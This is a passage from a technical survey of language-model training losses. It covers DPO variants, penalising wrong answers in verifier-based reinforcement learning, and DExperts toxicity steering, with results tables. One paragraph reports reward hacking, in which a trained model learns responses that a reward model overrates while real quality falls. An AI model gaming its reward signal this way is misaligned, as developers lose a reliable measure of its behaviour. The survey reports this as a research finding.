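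Most of these runs used $\beta = 2$ for rejections alone, which matches the formula because half of the actions were rejected, so $1/P_F = 2$. The runs also updated the reference model regularly, so the model kept proposing new actions and receiving new labels, which gives much more information than a fixed collection of bad examples.

A robot-stacking experiment used a fixed collection of 140,000 recorded attempts at picking up and stacking objects, many of them bad. A value network labelled the actions in the first 40,000 attempts as approved or rejected, so each situation had either an approved action or a rejected one, but not both. The imitation term used all 140,000 attempts and served the same purpose as the KL term.

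| Terms in the loss | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all attempts | 24 |
| Approved actions only | 27 |
| Approved actions and imitation | 26 |
| Rejected actions and imitation | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

Adding approvals to imitation hardly helped, while adding rejections tripled the reward. Imitation copies bad attempts along with good ones, and the loss term for rejected attempts counteracts some of the copying of bad ones. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they built the dataset to make this effect strong, with few good examples among the labelled attempts, and that it may be weaker in more natural data. Adding approvals to imitation and rejections still raised the reward from 77 to 93, so the two signals were not interchangeable.

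The language experiment used Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and 500,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The model wrote four responses to each prompt. A reward model ranked them, and the training program labelled the top two as approved and the other two as rejected. Training on only the approved or only the rejected responses raised the reward, though training on rejections alone again needed a large enough $\beta$. Using both raised the reward fastest, and the speed was competitive with DPO.

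It also led soonest to reward hacking, in which a model learns to write responses that the reward model overrates. Partway through training, GPT-4 began to prefer the trained model's answers less often, even though the reward stayed high. A method that makes better use of feedback can therefore exploit errors in that feedback sooner. Since the labels came from a reward model trained on people's comparisons, the experiment provides little evidence about how PMPO handles raw human approvals and rejections.

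### When separate weights protect the approved response

Separate terms allow unequal pushes on the approved and rejected responses, but they don't determine how unequal the pushes should be. Chen and colleagues worked this out by comparing losses on two numbers in their updates, $a$ for the push towards the approved response and $b$ for the push away from the rejected one.

| How $a$ and $b$ relate | Losses |
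|---|---|
| Always equal | DPO, IPO, R-DPO, TI-DPO |
| Unequal, but both depend on the comparison of the pair | CPO, SLiC-HF and RRHF, which add a constant to $a$; SimPO, which divides each by the response's length |
| Each depends only on its own response | KTO, DDRO and the DIL family |

Most of these are variants of DPO. Those in the last row compare each response separately with the reference model, so KTO needs no pairs.

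Using the gradients $g^+$ and $g^-$ from the earlier analysis of one small step, the approved response keeps its probability when $a\|g^+\|^2 \geq b\langle g^+, g^- \rangle$, and the rejected response doesn't gain when $a\langle g^+, g^- \rangle \leq b\|g^-\|^2$. Let $\rho$ be the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is usually positive in fine-tuning. Both conditions hold when

$$\rho\, \frac{\|g^-\|}{\|g^+\|} \;\leq\; \frac{a}{b} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{\rho}\, \frac{\|g^-\|}{\|g^+\|}$$

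Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. If the rejected gradient is 1.5 times as large as the approved one and their similarity is 0.8, the ratio has to lie between 1.2 and 1.875. DPO's ratio is always 1, so both responses would become less likely. Above 1.875, both would become more likely. The band narrows as the two responses become more similar and shrinks to a single point at a similarity of 1.

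A loss with separate terms can still miss the band, as DDRO did on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. CPO, whose band was wide, often pushed the approved response too hard and raised the probability of both responses. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed reward calibration, which can be added to almost any of these losses. At each step it rescales the two pushes so that their ratio equals $\|g^-\|/\|g^+\|$, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. To save time, it estimates gradient sizes from the model's last layer.

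On Mistral-7B, calibration raised DPO's average score over six benchmarks from 24.26 to 36.44, and DDRO's from 16.53 to 36.34. These gains are large because the uncalibrated runs had failed. On three of the six benchmarks, the two failed runs had identical scores, roughly at the level of guessing. For the five losses that had trained normally, calibration changed the average by between −0.05 and +0.39 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, DPO gained 0.48 points, and the largest gain for any loss was 1.33. So calibration seems useful for preventing failed runs, and the balance between approval and rejection matters less when training is stable.

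### Repairs that limit the rejected response

Other researchers changed DPO's formula instead of rescaling its gradients. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, argue that the rejected response dominates the loss, because its logarithm falls without limit as its probability approaches zero. Their Bounded-DPO replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture,

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^- \mid x) = \lambda\, \pi(y^- \mid x) + (1 - \lambda)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)$$

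which can never fall below $(1 - \lambda)$ times the reference model's probability. The table applies this to the three models from the first section that DPO could not tell apart, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$.

| | Approved | Rejected | DPO loss | Bounded-DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Both fall | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.223 | 0.754 |
| Approved rises, rejected falls | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.223 | 0.318 |
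| Both rise | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.223 | 0.189 |

The model in which both probabilities fall now has a higher loss than the reference model. Cho and colleagues proved that if training uses a single pair and the loss falls at every step, the approved response keeps at least $(1 - \lambda)$ times its original probability.

The last row shows the drawback, since the model with the lowest loss has made the rejected response *more* likely. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the rejected response can add at most $\beta \log 2$ to the margin, however far its probability falls. The log-probabilities of long responses easily change by tens of units, so training quickly reaches this limit, and the loss then depends almost entirely on the approved response. This suits a developer who worries about losing good answers better than one who needs to suppress a dangerous answer.

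On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, Bounded-DPO scored 27.15 with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 25.25 for DPO. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the scores were 74.28 and 72.73. On GSM8K, the smaller model improved from 27.45 to 29.95. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once, so gaps of this size could be partly due to chance.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens the push only when the rejected response is already unlikely. It multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate,

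$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. The gate is 0.99 when $s$ is 0.20, 0.5 when $s$ is 0.10 and 0.02 when $s$ is 0.02. This targets the penalties most responsible for squeezing. The gate also keeps the margin smaller, so DPO's shared weight shrinks more slowly and the approved response receives a stronger push for longer.

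On Pythia-410M, plain DPO lowered the log-probability of approved responses by 11.9 and that of unrelated responses by 27.6. With the gate, approved responses gained 1.2 and unrelated ones lost only 1.4. Approved responses also gained with the gate in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets, though plain DPO had caused little or no drop on LLaMA-7B, where the changes were −0.06 on one dataset and +1.13 on the other. Ren and Sutherland had found that fine-tuning on both approved and rejected responses before DPO helped, but on Pythia-410M approved responses still lost 12.2 with this method.

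The evidence that better probabilities produce better answers is weaker. Judge models compared answers to 30 prompts and chose the gated versions 52.0% to 68.7% of the time. Bidirectional negative feedback, another proposed loss, similarly weakens the push against a rejected response as that response becomes less likely, but it does not need preference pairs.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace likelihood displacement to the KL penalty from which DPO derives its loss. They proved that the DPO loss would be the same if that penalty covered only the labelled responses and ignored all others. Applied only to those responses, the penalty is smallest when each has fallen to $1/e$, or 37%, of its original probability. Their SquaredPO loss uses a different penalty, which is smallest when the probabilities haven't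 changed. The margin becomes

$$m = \beta \left[ \frac{\log t^+}{t^+} - \frac{\log t^-}{t^-} \right], \qquad t = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

One can read this as DPO with a $\beta$ that grows as a response becomes less likely. If the probability of an approved response starts to fall, its own $\beta$ rises and training pushes the probability back up more strongly.

The formula also makes training stop early. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.01 and the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 6 while the approved response's hasn't changed. SquaredPO's margin is already 24, so the weight on both responses is practically zero. DPO's margin is 0.06 and its weight is still 0.485, close to its starting value.

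Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts over four epochs, or passes through the data. Displacement under ordinary DPO nearly always worsened throughout training. Of the approved responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% became even less likely in every later epoch, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO.

| Epochs | Wins against the original model, DPO | Wins against the original model, SquaredPO |
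|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided the damage from long training, but it barely improved on the original model at any point. After one epoch, SquaredPO and DPO scored almost the same on general chat benchmarks, with DPO very slightly ahead. A developer who stops DPO after one epoch would therefore gain little by switching to SquaredPO. Pipano and colleagues didn't tune SquaredPO's settings, so it may have room to improve.

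All of these repairs use the approved response's probability as a sign that training is going well. Yuan (2026) gives a reason for caution in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*. Yuan trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on financial-filing tasks with a form of DPO that averages log-probabilities over tokens, and added a fine-tuning term that kept the approved responses' probability nearly constant. At least 96% of the growth in the margin between approved and rejected responses came from the rejected responses becoming less likely.

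Accuracy at extracting details from filings hardly changed, but accuracy at sorting queries into five categories fell by 30 points on average, from 93.75%. The preference data contained no examples of that sorting task. Yuan didn't run a version without the fine-tuning term, and the push away from rejected responses may not have caused the drop. But the result shows that a model can keep its approved responses and still lose an ability that nobody was measuring during training.

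### Li's comparison of 20 losses

Most of these methods come with experiments by their inventors, who choose the models, data and baselines. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared plain DPO with 19 alternatives in one codebase. Li used each loss to train the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct model on GSM8K maths problems with five random seeds, for 100 runs. Because 19 comparisons could produce apparent winners by luck, Li divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 19 (a Bonferroni correction).

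None of the alternatives was significantly better than DPO, which averaged 49.76%. SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. KTO scored 50.48%, 0.7 points above DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues had found an advantage of 13.5 points on the same test with a different model and training data. At 7 billion parameters, KTO was 3.6 points behind DPO. KTO's advantage evidently depends heavily on the setting. Li gave both methods the same learning rate, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues say that KTO usually works best with one two to ten times higher.

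Li concludes that changes to the loss are worth about one point and that developers can safely use plain DPO. The first claim is too strong for this evidence. ORPO scored 4.1 points above DPO and DPOP scored 3.9 points above it, but neither gain passed the corrected threshold, so five runs per loss were too few to rule out gains of that size. Both methods give extra support to the approved response, which may be relevant. ORPO includes a fine-tuning term for it, and DPOP adds a penalty when its probability falls below the reference model's.

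Li discovered that the software had ignored the random seed when ordering the data. Li also reports that 12 of the 20 losses ended training with identical values on all five seeds, which is hard to reconcile with the spread of accuracies listed for each of them. Li fixed the bug and reran five of the main methods, and their ranking did not change.

The ranking also doesn't hold for larger models. SimPO was the worst method at 1.5 billion parameters but the best at 7 billion, where it scored 85.8% and DPO scored 83.9%. Five methods whose GSM8K scores differed by up to 19.3 points scored within 0.54 points of one another on MATH, a harder test.

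The study is a good reason not to expect large gains in accuracy from a new loss. But it did not include PMPO, Bounded-DPO, Gradient-Gated DPO, bidirectional negative feedback or SquaredPO, and it used each method's default settings. It measured correct answers, mostly in maths, and did not test refusals, harmful requests or how unlikely the rejected outputs became. The model generated the preference pairs itself, so Li's results also provide little evidence about how KTO performs with unpaired human feedback, which Ethayarajh and colleagues designed it to use.

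## Reinforcing correct answers and penalising wrong ones separately

For many problems in maths and programming, developers can replace human preferences with a verifier. The model writes several answers to a problem, the verifier marks each one as correct or wrong, and training makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The cycle then repeats with new answers. This process doesn't require pairs of answers, so researchers can train on only the correct answers or only the wrong ones and see what the model learns from each.

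### Two halves of one objective

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, ran this experiment. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns −1, the average reward on a problem $x$ is

$$J(x) = \sum_{y \text{ correct}} \pi(y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_{y \text{ wrong}} \pi(y \mid x)$$

They trained some models on the first sum only, which reinforces correct answers, and others on the second sum only, which penalises wrong ones.

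If a computer could calculate these sums exactly, the choice wouldn't matter. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so any change that raises the first sum lowers the second by the same amount. But there are far too many possible answers to add up, so training estimates the sums from a few samples, and the two halves use those samples differently.

Suppose the model samples token $k$, which has probability $\pi_k$, and let $i$ be any other token. Up to a constant, Zhu and colleagues found that training changes the logits as follows:

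| | Sampled token $k$ | Any other token $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| In a correct answer | $+\pi_k(1-\pi_k)$ | $-\pi_k\,\pi_i$ |
| In a wrong answer | $-\pi_k(1-\pi_k)$ | $+\pi_k\,\pi_i$ |

The factor $\pi_k$ in every entry reflects how often the model samples the token. When the training program updates the model on one sampled token, it divides by the token's probability at sampling time. This cancels the factor and leaves a push of $1-\pi_k$, as in gradient ascent. But the model samples a token with a probability of 1% about once in a hundred tries, so the average push on that token is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. Penalties on very unlikely tokens, which cause the worst squeezing, are therefore rare when the wrong answers come from the model itself.

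Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, A and B, and one wrong solution, C, each treated as a single token. The table shows the effect of one update with a step size of 1.

| | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| Reinforce A | 0.628 | 0.231 | 0.141 |
| Penalise C | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.070 |

Reinforcing A takes probability away from B, although B is just as correct. The model then samples A more often, so A gets more reinforcement and B gets less. Penalising C keeps A and B equally likely, but if A had started out more likely than B, the penalty would have widened the gap. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports a similar process in real training, where some equally good ways of reasoning gradually lose probability because there are so few samples, and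 rarely recover.

### Results on maths problems

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in maths, on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH benchmark. The model wrote eight answers to each problem. The researchers tested two methods, one that only reinforces correct answers and one that only penalises wrong ones, against PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms that do both. GRPO scores each answer by comparing its reward with the average for all the answers to the same problem.

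They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 depends more on whether the model can still produce a variety of solutions.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
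| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |

On MATH, penalising only wrong answers raised pass@1 by 12.5 points, nearly as much as PPO's 13.4. Reinforcing only correct answers gave a similar gain at pass@1 but lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points. The model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability, fell quickly in that run but stayed close to its original level when training only penalised wrong answers.

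Penalising wrong answers made correct solutions more frequent, but on MATH it didn't change pass@256, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts. On AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, the difference in pass@256 between the original model and the trained one was just two problems.

An experiment with Qwen3-4B also suggests that the penalties mainly bring out existing ability. The model scored 94.5% on MATH at pass@1 with its mode for reasoning at length before answering turned on. Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode off. Its score reached 94.0% after training on wrong answers and 93.9% after GRPO, but did not improve after training on correct answers.

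Earlier negative-only methods needed a KL term or other text to keep the model stable. Here, the runs on wrong answers worked without a KL term. Zhu and colleagues point out that once the model stops making a mistake, it no longer generates examples of it to penalise, whereas a fixed dataset keeps supplying them. Performance still declined noticeably when they continued these runs for hundreds of steps.

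Zhu and colleagues therefore proposed Weighted-REINFORCE, which keeps the full penalty on wrong answers and multiplies the reward for correct ones by 0.1. It scored 76.6% on MATH at pass@1, matching PPO, and 96.7% at pass@256. It also did not show the decline in longer training. They recommend it for models with a strong prior, which already give correct solutions a reasonable probability. They tested only Qwen models, which are unusually good at maths for their size.

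### Models and tasks without a strong prior

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the result holds more widely. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems and on SynLogic, a collection of synthetic logic puzzles. For comparison, they used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that trains on both correct and wrong answers.

| Training | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, SynLogic |
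|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 32.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Both (DAPO) | 71.0 | 38.6 | 42.6 | 21.0 |
| Correct answers only | 70.3 | 35.7 | 24.8 | 13.0 |
| Wrong answers only | 68.7 | 36.9 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

On the logic puzzles, reinforcing correct answers produced large gains, but penalising wrong ones taught the models nothing. Qwen's entropy stayed high when training only penalised wrong answers, so keeping a model's output varied is not enough to make it learn.

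The results in the table suggest that negative-only training works only if the model can solve some of the problems before training starts. This condition is simpler than the one Wu and colleagues propose, which is that the model is already good at the task. They classify Llama as weak at maths, yet penalising its wrong answers worked slightly better on MATH500 than reinforcing its correct ones. Llama solved about a third of MATH500 before training, while neither model solved even 2% of the puzzles. A penalty moves probability to whatever else the model was likely to write, and for these puzzles nearly all of that was wrong too. A correct answer to such a puzzle contains much more information than another wrong one.

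Data leakage could be another reason for the success on maths. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 question, it completed the rest word for word 21% of the time, which suggests it had seen some of the questions during pretraining. Llama did so only 4% of the time, so leakage is unlikely to explain its gain. Penalties alone also raised Llama's score from 60.4% to 67.2% on a set of invented arithmetic operations that showed no sign of leakage.

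### Why most later studies keep both signals

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models and found that each performed best when trained with both signals. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on correct or wrong answers alone helped, but penalties alone only matched DAPO at pass@32. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned long reasoning by imitation, either signal alone damaged the model.

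When Qwen3-8B-Base trained only on correct answers, its responses became shorter until it guessed the final answer without any reasoning. When it trained only on wrong answers, it kept moving away from whatever it had just written and eventually produced garbled text. Reinforcing correct answers gives the model something to stay close to, and penalising wrong ones discourages guesses that turn out to be wrong.

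The length and style of training may explain part of the disagreement with Zhu and colleagues. Going by the batch sizes in the two papers, Tang and colleagues updated the model 16 times on each batch of answers, and Zhu and colleagues updated it four times. By the later updates, a wrong answer may already be unlikely, and penalising it further causes more squeezing. *ASymPO* (2026) examines a more extreme case, asynchronous training, in which the answers come from an older version of the model. It finds that penalising these wrong answers can destabilise training, so it gives the penalties less weight.

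Tang and colleagues still found that penalties should get more weight than rewards. When they varied the balance on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they got the best results by giving correct answers half the weight of wrong ones. Weighted-REINFORCE gives correct answers a tenth of the weight, but it had a higher average score than GRPO and DAPO across five benchmarks on all three models. On Qwen3-8B-Base, for example, it scored 45.3%, compared with 42.5% for GRPO and 44.1% for DAPO.

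Their own method, A3PO, reached 48.7%. It initially gives extra weight to unlikely tokens in correct answers and likely tokens in wrong ones, then gradually removes it. They chose each method's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks they report, so all these scores are probably somewhat too high. All three models derive from Qwen.

A larger experiment found that the best balance changes during training. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 competitive programming problems. Runs that weighted failures more heavily than successes learned quickly and kept entropy high. Later, their reward and pass@100 fell, and GRPO caught up.

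Decugis and colleagues traced this to differences among the failures. Correct programs had similar internal representations in the model, while those of failed programs varied widely. When training added up the updates from many failures, most of them cancelled out. This left mainly the effect they shared, which was to make tokens that aren't code less likely. The changes to the model's output layer concentrated in this one direction, leaving little room to learn anything else.

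Their own method adjusts the weights automatically during training. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), the later steps of ordinary training with both signals add little to pass@1 and mostly reduce pass@k at large $k$.

Training also needs both signals when problems have no single checkable answer. *EAPO* (2026) found that training on only one kind of response made models worse at open-ended question answering. On this task, heavier penalties raised the best performance a model could reach, and heavier rewards made training more stable.

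### Penalties on the correct parts of wrong answers

A wrong solution often contains many correct steps. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model counting the odd prime numbers below 30. The model lists the primes correctly and explains which ones to keep, but then leaves out 29 at the end and answers 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises every token in that solution equally, including those in the correct steps.

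To measure the effect, Deng and colleagues took small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and gave each a single GRPO update on one problem. They checked how much more likely the model's correct answers to that problem had become, then reset the model and moved to the next problem. For some problems, the correct answers became only slightly more likely, or even less likely, which they call lazy likelihood displacement. When they removed the penalties for wrong answers and repeated the update, the correct answers usually gained much more probability.

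Their explanation extends Razin and colleagues' analysis of DPO. A penalised token does the most harm when its hidden embedding resembles those of tokens in the correct answers and the model makes similar prediction errors in both places. A score based on this idea identified the affected problems moderately well. Of the ten problems it ranked most at risk, five or six were among the ten with the smallest gains, compared with about two for a random ranking.

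As in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, penalties held back similar good answers even though the model had written all the answers itself.

Deng and colleagues' remedy, NTHR, computes a similar score for every token in a wrong answer and weakens the penalty on tokens with high scores. These tend to be words from correct steps, such as "odd" and "prime" in the example. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

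| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.46 | 11.72 | 12.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.06 | 26.96 | 28.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.10 | 41.14 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.36 | 33.88 | 36.30 |

The gains are consistent but small, and they depend heavily on small test sets. The 3-billion-parameter model's whole improvement comes from one benchmark of 40 problems, where it solved 19 instead of 14. Its accuracy fell on two of the larger benchmarks.

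Removing the penalties lowered the average score for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 41.14 to 39.84, even though it usually made the sampled correct answers more likely. A larger increase in their probability is therefore a poor sign of better accuracy, probably because the model also needs to become less likely to make mistakes on new problems.

*ResRL* (2026) takes a similar approach to NTHR, limiting each penalty to the directions in the model's representations that correct answers don't share. Near misses are still worth training on, though. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, and cites earlier research in which models learned much more from near misses than from random errors. A near miss identifies the mistake more precisely, but it also contains the most correct material that a penalty could damage.

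### Verifiers that can only find mistakes

All of these experiments assumed that the verifier was right about both kinds of answer. In practice, showing that an answer is wrong is often easier than showing that it is right. A single failed test shows that a program has a bug, but passing two tests doesn't rule one out. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, call this one-sided verifiability and argue that a developer in this position should train only on the answers the verifier rejects.

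They first measured how uneven such verifiers are. For programming, the verifier was the small set of public tests that comes with each problem. In the CodeContests benchmark, this set averages 1.9 tests, compared with 12 in the full set. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the verifier checked whether the answer had the right format and used allowed values, but not whether it fit the clues. For the maths problems in OlympiadBench, the model searched its own solutions for errors. The figures are for Qwen3-4B before training.

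| Benchmark | Rejected answers that are wrong | Accepted answers that are wrong | Wrong answers that the verifier catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 100% | 24.0% | 89.2% |
| TACO (programming) | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

Almost every rejection is correct, while between a fifth and three quarters of the accepted answers are wrong. GRPO would reinforce all the accepted answers, including the wrong ones.

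Negative-Only Policy Optimization, or NOPO, applies the NPO loss, whose penalty fades as a rejected answer becomes less likely, to the answers that the verifier rejects. The model writes $G$ answers to each problem, and $c$ of them pass. The loss for that group is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NOPO}} = \frac{c}{G} \cdot \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i \text{ rejected}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(x, y_i)$$

The new part is the weight $c/G$ on each rejected answer, where $c/G$ is the share of answers in the group that passed. In a group of 16 answers with 4 passes, the 12 rejected answers each have a weight of 0.25, for a total of 3. With 12 passes, the 4 rejected answers each have a weight of 0.75, which also totals 3. Without the weight, the totals would be 12 and 4, and a group in which every answer failed would receive the largest total penalty, 16, instead of none.

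Ignoring those groups makes sense because penalties on a problem that the model almost never solves mostly push it from one mistake to another, as on the SynLogic puzzles. But the model then learns nothing from its hardest problems. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) instead uses groups in which every answer failed, giving the wrong answers different rewards based on the model's own probabilities.

NOPO is similar to GRPO. The simplest version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and does no further scaling, so each failed answer receives a penalty equal to the share of answers that passed. NOPO starts with the same penalty but lets it fade, and it does not reinforce the answers that passed.

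Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with 16 answers per problem, using only the partial verifiers. They then scored the models with full test suites or known answers. The first two columns show average pass@16 on the five benchmarks. The last column shows results for Qwen3-4B trained on CodeContests and tested on three other programming benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B, other benchmarks |
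|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.85 | 44.94 | 23.66 |
| GRPO | 48.93 | 48.27 | 23.30 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 50.69 | 48.84 | 27.68 |
| NOPO | 52.86 | 52.13 | 29.49 |

In the main results, the models were tested on the same problems they were trained on, so the transfer test is better evidence that they learned something general. In that test, GRPO's improvement disappeared, while most of the improvement from NOPO and Weighted-REINFORCE remained. Training on LiveCodeBench instead gave the same ranking.

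The weight $c/G$ accounts for a good part of NOPO's lead. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on TACO, NOPO averaged 41.44% on three other programming benchmarks. The NPO loss without the weight averaged 38.53%, and the plain penalty of Zhu and colleagues averaged 38.67%.

GRPO did better than NOPO in only one of the ten model-benchmark combinations, Qwen3-8B on OlympiadBench, where it scored 76.97% and NOPO scored 76.52%. Qwen3-8B caught fewer than 9% of its own wrong answers, which left NOPO with very little to learn from. A one-sided verifier therefore has to catch a reasonable share of mistakes as well as be right when it rejects an answer.

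Errors in the accepted answers still affect NOPO to some extent, because making rejected answers less likely must make accepted ones more likely as a group, including those that are wrong. But NOPO doesn't reinforce any particular wrong answer, and this seems to help. After training with NOPO on CodeContests, 16.6% of the answers that passed the public tests were wrong, down from 20.7%, whereas GRPO increased that share.

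NOPO also did better on pass@16. On CodeContests, GRPO raised pass@1 from 25.0% to 37.2%, while NOPO raised it only to 26.9%. The two methods were about equal at four attempts, but at 512 attempts NOPO reached 67.0%, while GRPO reached 48.5%. On LiveCodeBench, NOPO's pass@1 was slightly lower than the original model's.

A developer who needs one good answer would still do better with GRPO on these benchmarks. NOPO's advantage at 16 attempts is useful only if someone can find the correct answer among the 16, which is difficult when the available verifier accepts so many wrong ones.

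NOPO also did not solve the problem of long training. Xu and colleagues limited runs to 150 steps and warn that methods based mainly on penalties can eventually make entropy grow out of control. When this happened, they used the last checkpoint saved before the growth began.

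## Subtracting a separate model of bad outputs

All the methods so far change the model that writes the answers, and their penalties can also damage its good outputs. Subtracting an anti-expert's predictions during generation leaves that model unchanged. The anti-expert learns to write the unwanted text by ordinary imitation, which avoids the instability of gradient ascent.

### How DExperts combines three models

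Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, steered a base model with two others: an expert, which they fine-tuned on desirable text, and an anti-expert, which they fine-tuned on undesirable text. At each position, the three models produce logits $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ for every token in the vocabulary. The program then draws the next token from

$$\text{softmax}\big(z + \alpha(z^+ - z^-)\big)$$

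In terms of probabilities, the new probability of token $i$ is proportional to

$$p_i \left(\frac{p_i^+}{p_i^-}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering, and at zero the base model is unchanged.

To reduce toxicity, Liu and colleagues trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the raters had called toxic, and the expert on about 1.4 million that no rater had called toxic. The expert mainly provides a better contrast, because both models learn to write like online commenters, and subtracting one from the other cancels most of that shared style and leaves the difference in toxicity.

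For example, if the expert gives every token the same probability and $\alpha$ is 1, the formula divides each token's base probability by its anti-expert probability and rescales the results to sum to one.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Anti-expert | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Base divided by anti-expert | 5 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Result | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.03 |

C's probability falls almost to zero, while A and B keep their ratio of 5 to 3 because the anti-expert gives them the same probability. Gradient ascent on C would have widened the gap between A and B.

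### Nonsense tokens and the plausibility rule

Subtraction has a different weakness, which is that it can favor a token to which both models assign very low probability. Suppose the vocabulary also contains a nonsense token, D, with a probability of 0.0001 in the base model and 0.000001 in the anti-expert. Its ratio is 100, while the other three ratios add up to 8.25, so D ends up with 92% of the probability.

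This happens with real models. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, subtracted a small model's log-probabilities from a large one's. In a sentence that should have continued with "1961", the token "NetMessage" got the highest score because its probability was $3 \times 10^{-9}$ in the large model but only $8 \times 10^{-14}$ in the small one.

They fix this with a plausibility rule. The program considers only tokens whose probability in the large model is at least a tenth of the most likely token's. In the example, the cutoff is 0.05, which removes D and restores the earlier result.

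The rule also prevents the opposite error. Once a model has written "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so subtraction leaves it with a score near zero and worse tokens can score higher. But no other token passes the cutoff, so the program has to choose "orn". As a similar safeguard, DExperts considers only the base model's most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 90%.

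Such a cutoff limits the effect of subtraction. If all the plausible continuations are bad, the program can only choose the least bad of them.

### Toxicity and sentiment results

Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 harmless prompts and $\alpha = 2$. For each prompt, they generated 25 short continuations and checked whether an automatic classifier rated any of them toxic. They measured fluency as perplexity under a larger GPT-2 model, where lower is better, and diversity as the proportion of distinct three-token sequences.

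| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.45 | 0.85 |
| Expert's own text | 46.4% | 40.61 | 0.86 |
| More pretraining on non-toxic text | 36.0% | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| GeDi, an earlier steering method | 21.7% | 60.03 | 0.83 |
| Base model and anti-expert | 19.1% | 52.02 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, all three models | 12.8% | 32.41 | 0.84 |

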